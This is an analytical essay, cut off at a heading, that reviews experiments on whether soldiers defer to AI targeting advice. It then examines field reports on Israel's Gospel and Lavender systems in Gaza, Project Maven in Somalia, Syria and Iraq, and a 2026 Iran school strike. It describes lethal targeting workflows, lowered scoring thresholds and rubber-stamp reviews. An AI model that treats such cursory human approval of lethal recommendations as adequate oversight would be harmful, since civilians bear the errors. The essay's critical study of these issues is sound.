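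The published totals allow a rough correction. If half of the AI's advice was correct, cadets switched to correct advice in about 29 of the 258 trials where they received it, and the public in about 78 of 796. During practice, the cadets had been right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, the cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those trials and the public in about 382. The cadets would then have accepted correct advice about half the time when they needed it, and the public about a fifth of the time. The time limit and the obscured features probably made the cadets less accurate than during practice, but even if only 60 percent of their first answers were right, they would have accepted correct advice 28 percent of the time when they needed it. On these estimates, the cadets were better than the public at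 using good advice and at resisting bad advice.

The practice scores may also help explain why the public followed more wrong advice. With two possible answers, the public's 52 percent is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the advised answer. The difference between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation.

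The advice was right only about half the time, so anyone who could identify the aircraft did best to ignore it, though participants could not have known this at the start. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The description of the adviser made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Believing good test results is sensible in a real headquarters, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one.

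Military training might explain the cadets' lower error rate, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. The share of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, whereas among cadets it was seven points smaller. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

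### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team by remote control and watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip a stranger appeared near the team, and the trainee could fire with a mouse click or let the clip run out. In the scenario, the area was hostile and civilians there carried weapons, so the trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

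Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software puts on a video feed, with a box and a caption such as "vehicle". The labels were correct in some clips and false in others, and neither kind had a statistically significant effect on how often the trainees decided correctly.

The lack of an apparent effect is more surprising because the trainees made many mistakes that correct labels could have helped them avoid. In one set of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, as their format suggests, the trainees decided correctly in about 93 percent of the sharper clips with a rifle but only 29 percent of those with a camera, which means they shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten.

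The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By the same calculation, correct labels could have changed the 29 percent to anything between about 22 and 38 percent without the researchers detecting it. In a second set of clips, showing either a gun or a phone, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time in the sharper footage, which left little room for labels to improve their accuracy.

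In the blurrier clips of the cabin, where labels might be expected to matter most, trainees did somewhat worse without labels than with them, but this difference could be due to chance. Their estimated performance was also better with false labels than with correct ones, which would be odd if they were relying on the labels' content.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar device. They also note that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. They had expected the tools to have some effect. Optimists hope they will prevent mistakes, while pessimists fear what Cummings called moral buffering, in which people feel less guilty about a decision because they can share the blame with a machine. Both views assume that the person at the screen will pay attention to the tool.

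### A replica of a targeting system

The largest experiments with military personnel took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky replicated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants made simulated targeting decisions using intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable for a mistake.

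*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars have too often assumed without testing. Research on civilian uses of AI had already suggested that people hesitate to rely on algorithms when the stakes are high.

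The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. If a strike would kill many civilians, refusing it may be right whoever recommended it. An officer might also reasonably demand stronger evidence from a new system than from an experienced analyst.

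Officers may prefer human analysts and still approve AI recommendations carelessly. Suppose they approve 90 percent of the strikes that analysts propose and 80 percent of those that software proposes, without reading either kind of file properly. The lower rate for software would look like distrust, but they would still be approving most of its proposals without proper review. The experiments therefore do not contradict press reports that officers in Gaza spent as little as 20 seconds on each approval.

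The researchers also tested "explainable AI", features that show users some of the reasons or data behind a recommendation. According to the article's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in a blog post (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), these features reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. A commenter on the post describes the explanations as three points of source data attached to each strike.

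A smaller gap is an improvement only if people become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Participants might approve more AI-recommended strikes because they understand the intelligence, or because a list of reasons makes almost any strike look well founded. Drawing on a review of earlier research, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A stronger test would include wrong recommendations with plausible explanations and measure how often officers caught them.

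According to the abstract, some of the variation in trust also came from participants' predispositions. The same commenter reports that approval was more common among men, political conservatives and those who felt vengeful towards the enemy. If so, approval may depend on who reviews a file as well as on the software that produced it.

### Robot advisers and opinions about AI

Some experiments have found that people defer to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in an uncertain visual task and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants reversed their identifications and their decisions about killing in response to the robot's disagreements, even though these were random.

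A robot that disagrees at random provides no information about who is an enemy, so people who are right more than half the time will make more mistakes if they let it change their minds. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and people trusted the most human-looking version only modestly more than the least human-looking one.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One participant with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought the robot might be useful for intelligence but were reluctant to accept its moral reasoning. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

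These comments are weak evidence that the robot had no influence. People who adopt a suggestion can easily find a reason for it afterwards and may sincerely believe the reason came first. To measure influence, researchers need to compare the choices of people who got different advice, as Holbrook and colleagues did, or record a choice before and after the advice. However, most of the experiments tested identification, so they give little information about moral advice. A person could reasonably accept software's identification of a launcher but reject its advice on how many deaths destroying the launcher would justify.

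In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what makes senior officers willing to trust AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes a survey experiment about AI on the battlefield that varied nine attributes, covering how a force uses the technology, the results and who oversees it.

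The officers at the war colleges trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left humans some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. Lushenko treats these findings as evidence against claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The survey shows that officers distinguish between kinds of system. But Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and the officers had no actual recommendation to accept or refuse. An officer may favour strict human control in a survey and still approve recommendations quickly once a staff starts using the system. Lushenko notes that military leaders set the norms for their subordinates, so officers may adopt AI partly because others expect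 them to.

### Why the results differ

| Task | What participants could check | How advice arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or enemy aircraft | Visible features of the aircraft | After their own first answer | Cadets seldom switched to wrong advice |
| Shoot or hold fire at a stranger | What they saw in the video | As labels on the video | No detectable effect of labels |
| Approve or refuse an airstrike | The intelligence in front of them | As the basis for the strike | Less approval for AI than for human sources, until they got more detail |
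| Enemy or civilian, with a robot adviser | Uncertain visual evidence | As disagreement with their own judgement | People reversed their decisions |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kahn and colleagues measured how often people switched to wrong advice, while the Israeli researchers measured whether people preferred a human source. The West Point cadets sometimes followed wrong AI advice, but by the Israeli measure they would show neither bias nor aversion, because they switched almost as often for a human (6.1 percent of trials) as for an AI (6.5 percent).

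Participants' ability to check the advice seems to explain some of the remaining difference. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger, and seem to have relied on what they saw even when they were mistaken. Participants in the robot experiments had less certain evidence and deferred to the advice. This fits the formula, since people should give advice more weight when their own judgement is less accurate, although they should give random advice no weight however inaccurate their own judgement is.

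If that explanation were sufficient, the Israeli personnel would have relied heavily on the software, because they could not inspect the building and had to judge the strike from the intelligence in front of them. Expected civilian deaths may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought that they would have to answer for the strike, and that a human analyst's advice would be easier to defend than a machine's. That would be the opposite of moral buffering, but the experiments did not test who would get the blame.

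The order of events also differs. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which gave them something to defend. An officer who receives a file from an AI system usually learns of the target and the recommendation together, and may never form an independent opinion. The Israeli experiments come closest to this situation. The West Point results may therefore understate how much officers defer to AI advice when they see it first.

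What researchers told participants about the tool probably also mattered. Dobos and colleagues had warned their participants that the labels could be false, and the cadets switched more readily to advice from a source described as well tested. Soldiers using a system in service get similar cues from instructors and from commanders who publicly praise its speed.

### Time limits in these experiments

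None of these studies reports the effect of time pressure on its own. Kahn and colleagues combined time limits of seven or ten seconds with obscured features to make the task harder, and reported no separate estimate for time. In the Australian test, every clip lasted about 20 seconds. The Israeli researchers compared sources of intelligence, expected collateral damage and amounts of information. Lushenko varied descriptions of AI systems, and Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot's body and appearance. Horowitz and Kahn did not test time constraints because they regarded the link between time pressure and automation bias as well established in other fields.

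That link is plausible, since someone who has no time to check a recommendation has to accept or reject it as it stands. In the model of accumulating evidence, a recommendation that arrives with the picture would give one answer a head start, much as prejudgement does. If people treat advice this way, wrong advice will do more damage under a tight deadline. But a very short deadline could have the opposite effect, because people would have no time to read the advice and would rely on their first impression.

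An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving officers the same files and recommendations and randomly assigning each officer ten seconds, two minutes or ten minutes to decide. If officers approve a larger share of wrong recommendations as the time limit gets shorter, but the same share of correct ones, the deadline is weakening their scrutiny. If both shares rise, officers are becoming more willing to approve any recommendation. The files would have to include facts that an officer could find in two minutes but not in ten seconds, or extra time could not help much.

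### From a short test to weeks of work

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey. An operations staff may use the same software for weeks, and the staff's habits could change in ways a short test cannot capture.

Scepticism towards an AI adviser that is often wrong is poor evidence of how the same person would treat one that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Their own AI adviser was wrong about half the time. If a targeting system were wrong once in 100 recommendations, a participant who saw 12 of them would have only an 11 percent chance of meeting at least one error, so an experimenter who wanted to study errors would have to add more. An officer who reviewed 50 files a day would meet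 an error about every two days, and the 99 correct recommendations in between would give the officer good reason to stop looking closely.

None of the military experiments measured errors of omission either. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure them because participants could correct an answer only when an adviser had offered a recommendation. Yet Talbert's triage trap would be expected to produce these errors. To measure them, researchers would have to hide a target or a group of civilians in material that the software ranks as unimportant, then see whether a staff finds it.

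Participants also worked alone, with no queue of other files, no colleagues waiting for an answer and no commander asking why approvals had slowed. A real staff includes lawyers and analysts who might catch one another's mistakes, but its members might also assume that somebody else has checked. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can create over-reliance by ordering personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if none of them is individually biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could also study more experienced officers, who may respond differently from cadets.

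All of the experiments also asked people for one decision at a time, so they did not measure what happens when software produces many more targets. Shereshevsky considers this increase a more serious danger than automation bias, though the argument is theoretical. The law does not require a force to attack every lawful target, and in the past many targets survived because nobody had time to find them. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the human staff's proposals, they would authorise 90 strikes a year. If they distrusted the AI and approved only 60 percent of its proposals, they would still authorise 90 strikes in three days.

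## Field records from Gaza, Somalia and Syria

Shereshevsky's imagined AI system finds half as many targets in a day as a human staff finds in a year. Aviv Kohavi described a larger increase in Gaza in 2023, just after he retired as chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said analysts used to produce 50 new targets there a year, and a new system produced 100 a day. The Washington Post reported his remark in December 2024, in an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Outsiders rely mostly on leaks, casualty counts and official denials to learn how officers handled so many proposals. These sources are less precise than an inquiry's timeline or a laboratory's data, but they concern real decisions to kill people.

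### How Gospel and Lavender produce targets

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two main targeting tools in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. The fullest public account of Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that the software scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

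Lavender is trained on data about known militants and scores other people by how closely they resemble them. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant raises a person's score, as does changing phones or addresses often. Staff set the threshold score for a potential target, and at one point 37,000 people were above it. One officer said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets. The software then sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

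According to the Post's sources, Gospel also combines the output of Lavender and many other programs. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when burying rockets, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. This shortened the search but need not have reduced the time anyone spent deliberating.

Before the war in Gaza, an Israeli analyst needed at least two independent sources to propose a target. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the proposal before it entered the target bank, a list of precise coordinates for future attacks. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israel bombed so many targets that the bank soon ran low, and about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at a targeting centre to refill it.

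Abraham's sources describe a shorter process for attacking a man whom Lavender had marked as a low-ranking militant. An officer confirmed that the target was male. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when he entered his family's home. A targeting officer marked the house for bombing, staff compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit, and the air force attacked, usually with unguided bombs. Relatively junior officers could start this process. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

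A senior commander might not know that software had proposed a target. A former official told the Post that reports to the leadership treated findings from algorithms and human sources the same, and doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference. In the Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system, personnel were warier of intelligence from AI than from officers, but a commander can't apply that caution without knowing that a recommendation came from AI.

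### Where the 20 seconds come from

The claim that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each approval comes from one of Abraham's six sources, a senior officer whom the article calls B. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, adding that he did dozens a day and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. He was referring to the check that the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so if the target was female, the software had probably made a mistake. An officer could usually tell the target's sex from a voice. The expected civilian deaths still had to be examined afterwards.

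The 20-second figure is therefore one man's recollection of how long one step took for low-ranking targets early in the war. People often repeat it as the time an officer took to approve a strike, and Abraham's introduction can be read that way because it describes the 20 seconds as the time spent "before authorizing a bombing". *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), posted on the international law blog Opinio Juris nine days after Abraham's article, kept the detail about the target's sex.

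A queue does not seem to have forced B. to be so quick, since by his own numbers, sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but he said the checks were short because officers had looked more carefully at first and stopped when the system seemed to be right most of the time. The army had also allowed this. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence.

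The IDF rejected this account in a reply to *The Guardian*. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently. Much of the reply describes the rules, and that part could be accurate even if B. spent 20 seconds on each man. The denial that the IDF used AI for prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but he also insisted that humans made the final decisions.

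The Post reported a much wider range of times, from three minutes to five hours, for vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. This range covers both tools, and perhaps senior commanders as well as foot soldiers, so it does not contradict B.'s account of low-ranking men. The Post's sources also said that the military had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. One source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The same source accepted that halving the work was reasonable in a war, and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

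In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders demanded before a strike. They are right that the required confidence mattered, and B. never mentioned a 20-second deadline. But the investigation does not rule out that some operators took only 20 seconds, and its description of a minimal check matches B.'s account.

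It is unknown how common such checks were. The sources spoke anonymously, partly because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, and nobody has published a log of review times. Abraham and the Post may also have interviewed some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. But B. defended the software and described his own work unflatteringly, so he is unlikely to have invented the figure to discredit the army. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the evidence suggests the IDF was more concerned with speed than with accuracy.

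### Review time, accepted error and permitted deaths

People who argue about how many seconds an officer spends on a target are mixing up that time with two other things commanders can set separately, the share of wrong identifications the force accepts and the number of civilians it may kill to hit one person.

| | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | About 20 seconds to check the sex of a low-ranking target | Three minutes to five hours, but sometimes no confirmation | Independent examination by an analyst |
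| Accepted error | About 10 percent | No overall rate | Denies that AI identifies militants |
| Civilian deaths permitted for a low-ranking target | Up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks, with a temporary cut to five | About 15, citing the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | No fixed number, since staff assess each target individually |

The targeting centre probably had enough staff to spend more than 20 seconds on each person. If its 300 soldiers worked 12-hour shifts, they had 3,600 working hours a day between them. Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take 206 hours of work, which the centre could finish in under an hour and a half. At three minutes each, the list would take about half a day, and at an hour each about ten days. Only the five-hour review, which would take 51 days, was plainly impractical. The real times would be longer, because the soldiers had other targets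 to vet and not all of them were analysts. Even so, the size of the staff does not explain the 20-second checks. B. recalled superiors shouting at his team to bring them more targets, and that pressure may be a better explanation.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Confirming that the person with the phone was male could not catch these mistakes, however long it took. Extra minutes would have helped only if officers had used them to find out who was carrying the phone.

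The accepted error rate of ten percent, which would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, is uncertain because the hand-checked sample measured accuracy at only one setting of the software. Lowering the threshold brings in people who look less like known militants, so the share of mistakes normally rises. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, a looser category than fighting for it, and one source said the training data had included civil defence workers. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, and conclude that the system violates international humanitarian law.

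B. defended accepting the errors by saying that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nearly everyone he worked with had lost somebody on 7 October. His concern is serious, since grief and anger can distort judgement as much as haste can. But it only supports using software to rate suspects, not acting on the ratings without checking them. An angry officer can still look up who owns a phone, and doing so does not introduce emotion into the software's rating.

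A simple calculation shows how much the third variable matters. Let e be the share of marked people who are not militants, and c the number of other civilians who would die in the house. If officers check nothing, the average number of civilians killed for each marked person is:

(1 − e) × c + e × (c + 1) = c + e

One of Abraham's sources described a typical case as one militant and ten civilians, usually women and children. With ten civilians and an error rate of 10 percent, the average is 10.1 civilian deaths per planned strike. A perfect review would cancel the tenth of strikes aimed at misidentified people and reduce the average to nine. Lowering the limit from 15 civilians to five would stop the strike on that house, at least while the family was home. B. remembered this happening when the limit fell for a time. He said it became very difficult to attack, and then the limit rose again.

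The calculation assumes that the bomb kills everyone in the house, and it treats all civilian deaths alike. A review would still prevent the strikes that are hardest to defend, those that kill a household but no militant. But if the testimony is accurate, the permitted number of civilian deaths affected the toll in Gaza far more than the seconds spent on each file. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Software did not change the limit, but a long list of low-ranking targets meant that the new limit could apply to many more strikes.

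The limit also replaced some of the deliberation. Abraham's sources said that it applied to all low-ranking targets, that nobody weighed a particular man's military value against the risk to the people around him, and that this saved time. The IDF denies working this way. If the sources are right, the limit settled the most important moral question in advance, even if a commander had an hour to consider each strike.

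Software also supplied some of the estimates that staff compared with the limit. A soldier told the Post about a planned bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, a traffic-light display turned green and the file could go to a commander. The method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. It also used counts for a whole district, which could look nearly empty while several families sheltered in one house. A block that normally housed 80 people could get a green light with 20 still inside. The soldier thought telephoning residents would have been more accurate, but much slower. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data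 and inexact approximations.

The IDF told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Better-sorted intelligence could do that, but the IDF has not published figures that would let anyone compare strikes with and without the software. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China, said it had greatly increased the pace but doubted that it had improved quality.

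Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Each file had a named target, an estimate of civilian deaths and an approval, so someone who reviewed one file carefully might find nothing wrong. On this view, the harm comes from the number of files and the limits applied to all of them. Slower review would do little about either unless it also reduced the number of strikes.

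More testimony may soon be available. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on a partisan website, describes a forthcoming documentary, *NAZA*, in which 24 Israeli intelligence personnel discuss automated targeting and the limits on civilian deaths that commanders authorised in advance. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has demanded criminal indictments. Their accounts could show whether B.'s habits were unusual, though they would still be based on memory.

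### Somalia before and after Maven

Witnesses in Gaza have described how people used the software, but nobody can compare the results with those of an otherwise similar war without it. Records from Somalia cover the periods before and after Project Maven arrived, but there is hardly any testimony about how officers reached their decisions. The US military brought the project's computer vision to Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses that date to divide the records of Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which cover two years on each side.

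| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

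The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a difference in rates that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four. The figures still count against the claim that Maven made strikes much safer for civilians, because the observed rate rose.

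Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians, even without new software.

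The increase seems to have begun before Maven arrived. The War Horse, an American news site about the military, cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If Airwars counted strikes the same way in both data sets, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes fell outside 2016, nearly all of them presumably in 2017. That is about four a month, up from fewer than two in 2016. After Maven arrived, the rate rose again to a little over six a month, and Maven may have contributed to that second increase.

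Later years also fit a political explanation better than a technical one. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* that, by the US military's count, strikes in Somalia reached a record 63 in 2019 and did not exceed that number until 2025, when they jumped to 124. The Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout that period, but the jump came in the year Trump returned to office.

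The number of civilian casualties in Somalia is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two from more than a decade of strikes and raids there, a woman and a child it killed near El Buur in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into the El Buur strike, which found that the forces had followed standard procedures. The strike happened four months after Maven's arrival, but the military has not disclosed whether Maven was used in it.

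Google was the Pentagon's first partner on Maven, and Palantir took over after Google withdrew in 2018. The version that reached Somalia in 2017 therefore preceded Palantir's command platform, and it mainly recognised objects in drone video. A tool like this would increase the number of possible targets without necessarily shortening the time a commander had for each. Manson reports that early models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on footage from there.

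The headline of the version in The Intercept, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events accurately but encourages readers to assume that AI caused the rise. The article itself names the looser rules and a greater use of private contractors as other factors, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the public cases. Palantir responded that its technology helps to protect civilians in war. To test either view, a researcher would need to know which of the 153 strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses, and then compare them with strikes under the same rules that did not.

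### The car at Barisha

One case from Syria links the software more directly to an attack. One night in October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Manson's book, on which Shabibi relies, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

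The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only when Manson's book came out in 2026.

If this account is right, Maven worked as its designers intended and found a vehicle that people had overlooked. In another case, the vehicle might have carried fighters coming to attack the raiding party. But finding a vehicle is only the first step of the kill chain, and somebody still had to establish who was in it. The public record does not show how long the commander had, what the alert looked like, or whether anyone tried to identify the passengers. The commander may have had only seconds to choose between the safety of the raiding party and that of unknown people in a car, or there may have been time for a further check that nobody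 made.

Without the software, the three men might have driven home unnoticed. Barisha is an example of the danger Shereshevsky described, that people who once escaped attack because nobody saw them can now be seen. However, one case is not enough to establish how often the same software has revealed a real ambush or shown a pilot that a road was full of civilians.

AI's role in a strike can be hard to establish even when officials have publicly acknowledged it. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian known to have died in strikes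 that officials had acknowledged were AI-assisted. But Central Command later said that it "did not know" about AI's part in them. If it kept no record of which strikes the software had influenced, even full access to its files would not let researchers compare those strikes with the others.

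## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

American officials spoke more openly about Maven after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Almost everything known about the cause comes from journalists and their anonymous sources. They agree that the military's records of the site were years out of date, but disagree about how much haste, software and staff cuts contributed to the strike.

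### One target every 86 seconds

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude does not create targets directly; it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, so the figure attributed to Claude may actually be the number of targets struck.

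More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. By the tenth day the total was over 5,000, so the pace after the first day had fallen by more than half, to roughly 440 a day, or one every three and a quarter minutes. A total of about 13,000 for the first month would mean that the force roughly maintained that rate.

The 86 seconds is an average gap between targets and does not measure how long an officer spent on each, because several teams can review targets at once. Even if staff had done all their reviewing on the day of the strikes, 14 people working in parallel could have given each target 20 minutes, and 42 people could have given each one an hour. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets.

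Staff had also prepared many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti's sources said the compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers check. Human reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A former senior defence official, cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said specialists designate buildings years in advance, with layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike.

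Final approval could have taken much less than 86 seconds per target, because commanders can approve a whole list at once. A commander who spent two hours on a list of 1,000 targets would have had about seven seconds for each.

Reports about the staff's work are more useful than the strike rate. In September 2026, Bloomberg published a long investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its finding that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left personnel with far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the war.

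Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes, but two summaries of the report differ on what that work was. According to Erfan, it included both building and vetting the lists. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions only work on proposed target lists. Compiling a list in minutes need not harm anyone, but properly vetting 1,000 targets in minutes would take a great many people.

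### How a naval building became a school

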